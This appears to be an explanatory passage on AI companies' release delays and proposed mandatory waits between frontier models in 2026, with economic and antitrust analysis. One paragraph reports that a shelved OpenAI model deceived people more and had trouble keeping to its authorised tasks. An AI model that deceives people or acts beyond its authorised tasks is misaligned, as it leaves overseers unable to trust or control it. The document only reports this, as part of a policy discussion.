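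In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in the company's framework, which it was also rewriting, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had paused training for two weeks and tightened its security after a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic, which usually sounded more cautious than OpenAI, said its most capable models did not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

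OpenAI then shelved a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

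OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, came on 17 November, 17 to 47 days after the planned one. In that time Google and then Anthropic took first place on the Intelligence Index. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September and about as many in December.

A company whose users stay mostly out of habit could evidently withstand a few weeks of delay. Anthropic had no users to keep in 2022, so its delay hurt it much more. This suggests that caution is easiest for established leaders, whose mistakes also reach the most people. The example is limited because OpenAI had another model almost ready and Bloomberg had already reported that its growth was under pressure, so a longer delay might have had very different effects.

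### Proposals for a shared wait

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him. Each could have slowed his own company, but none wanted to do so while the others continued. Amodei had described this prisoner's dilemma two years earlier, and a law is one way out of it. A private agreement between competitors to delay their products could also violate antitrust law.

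In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed legislation for frontier developers that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. It would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

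The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is long compared with the gap between the leading companies. Rivals matched Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in 12 and 20 days in the autumn of 2026. A company that waited alone could expect competitors to pass it, so the proposal makes sense only if it binds them all. A company could still sell its new model during the wait.

If leading companies release a major model about every four months, and the wait stopped all work on the next one, the interval between releases would grow from 120 days to between 180 and 210, slowing progress by a third or slightly more. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working and only a much stronger model would trigger the wait.

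Companies the law does not cover are the harder problem. Open-weight models, the best of them Chinese, were probably four to eight months behind the leaders in 2026. American companies would lose between a quarter and three quarters of that lead if they made no progress for 60 to 90 days while Chinese companies continued. They would lose less if followers depend on learning from the leaders' models, because slowing the leaders would slow the followers too. Nobody has measured that dependence well enough to choose a safe number of days.

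An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. The US government had reportedly asked for 90 days before companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

### The objection that such rules protect the leaders

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. Amodei has faced this charge for years. In 2024 he told Perrigo it was "just not true" that much of what Anthropic advocated would help large companies.

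Parts of the plan would favour large companies. Audits, risk assessments and resident evaluators cost roughly the same whether a developer has a hundred customers or a hundred million. A compulsory wait is also easier for a company with other income. At its expected rate for 2026, OpenAI would use up $7 billion to $11 billion of cash in 60 to 90 days, while Alphabet would still make a profit. The wait might therefore protect Google most.

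The wait itself is a weaker example of capture, because the first company to build a much stronger model would be the first to stop, while competitors just behind it could keep working until they reached the same level. Anthropic led Artificial Analysis' Progress Index on 3 December 2026, so the rule Amodei was proposing might well have applied to his own company first. Start-ups far from the frontier would not have to wait.

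Safety and competition conflict in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If the teams are fully hostile to each other and nobody knows any team's capabilities, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. A competition authority would usually want the opposite, and during the same months an American court in the search case was trying to give Google's rivals more access to the market. How much weight to give each aim depends on how close AI is to the single decisive race that the model assumes. For the chatbots of 2022 to 2026, having several competitors and a valuable second place was good for customers, and it also meant that each company could have waited longer than it did.
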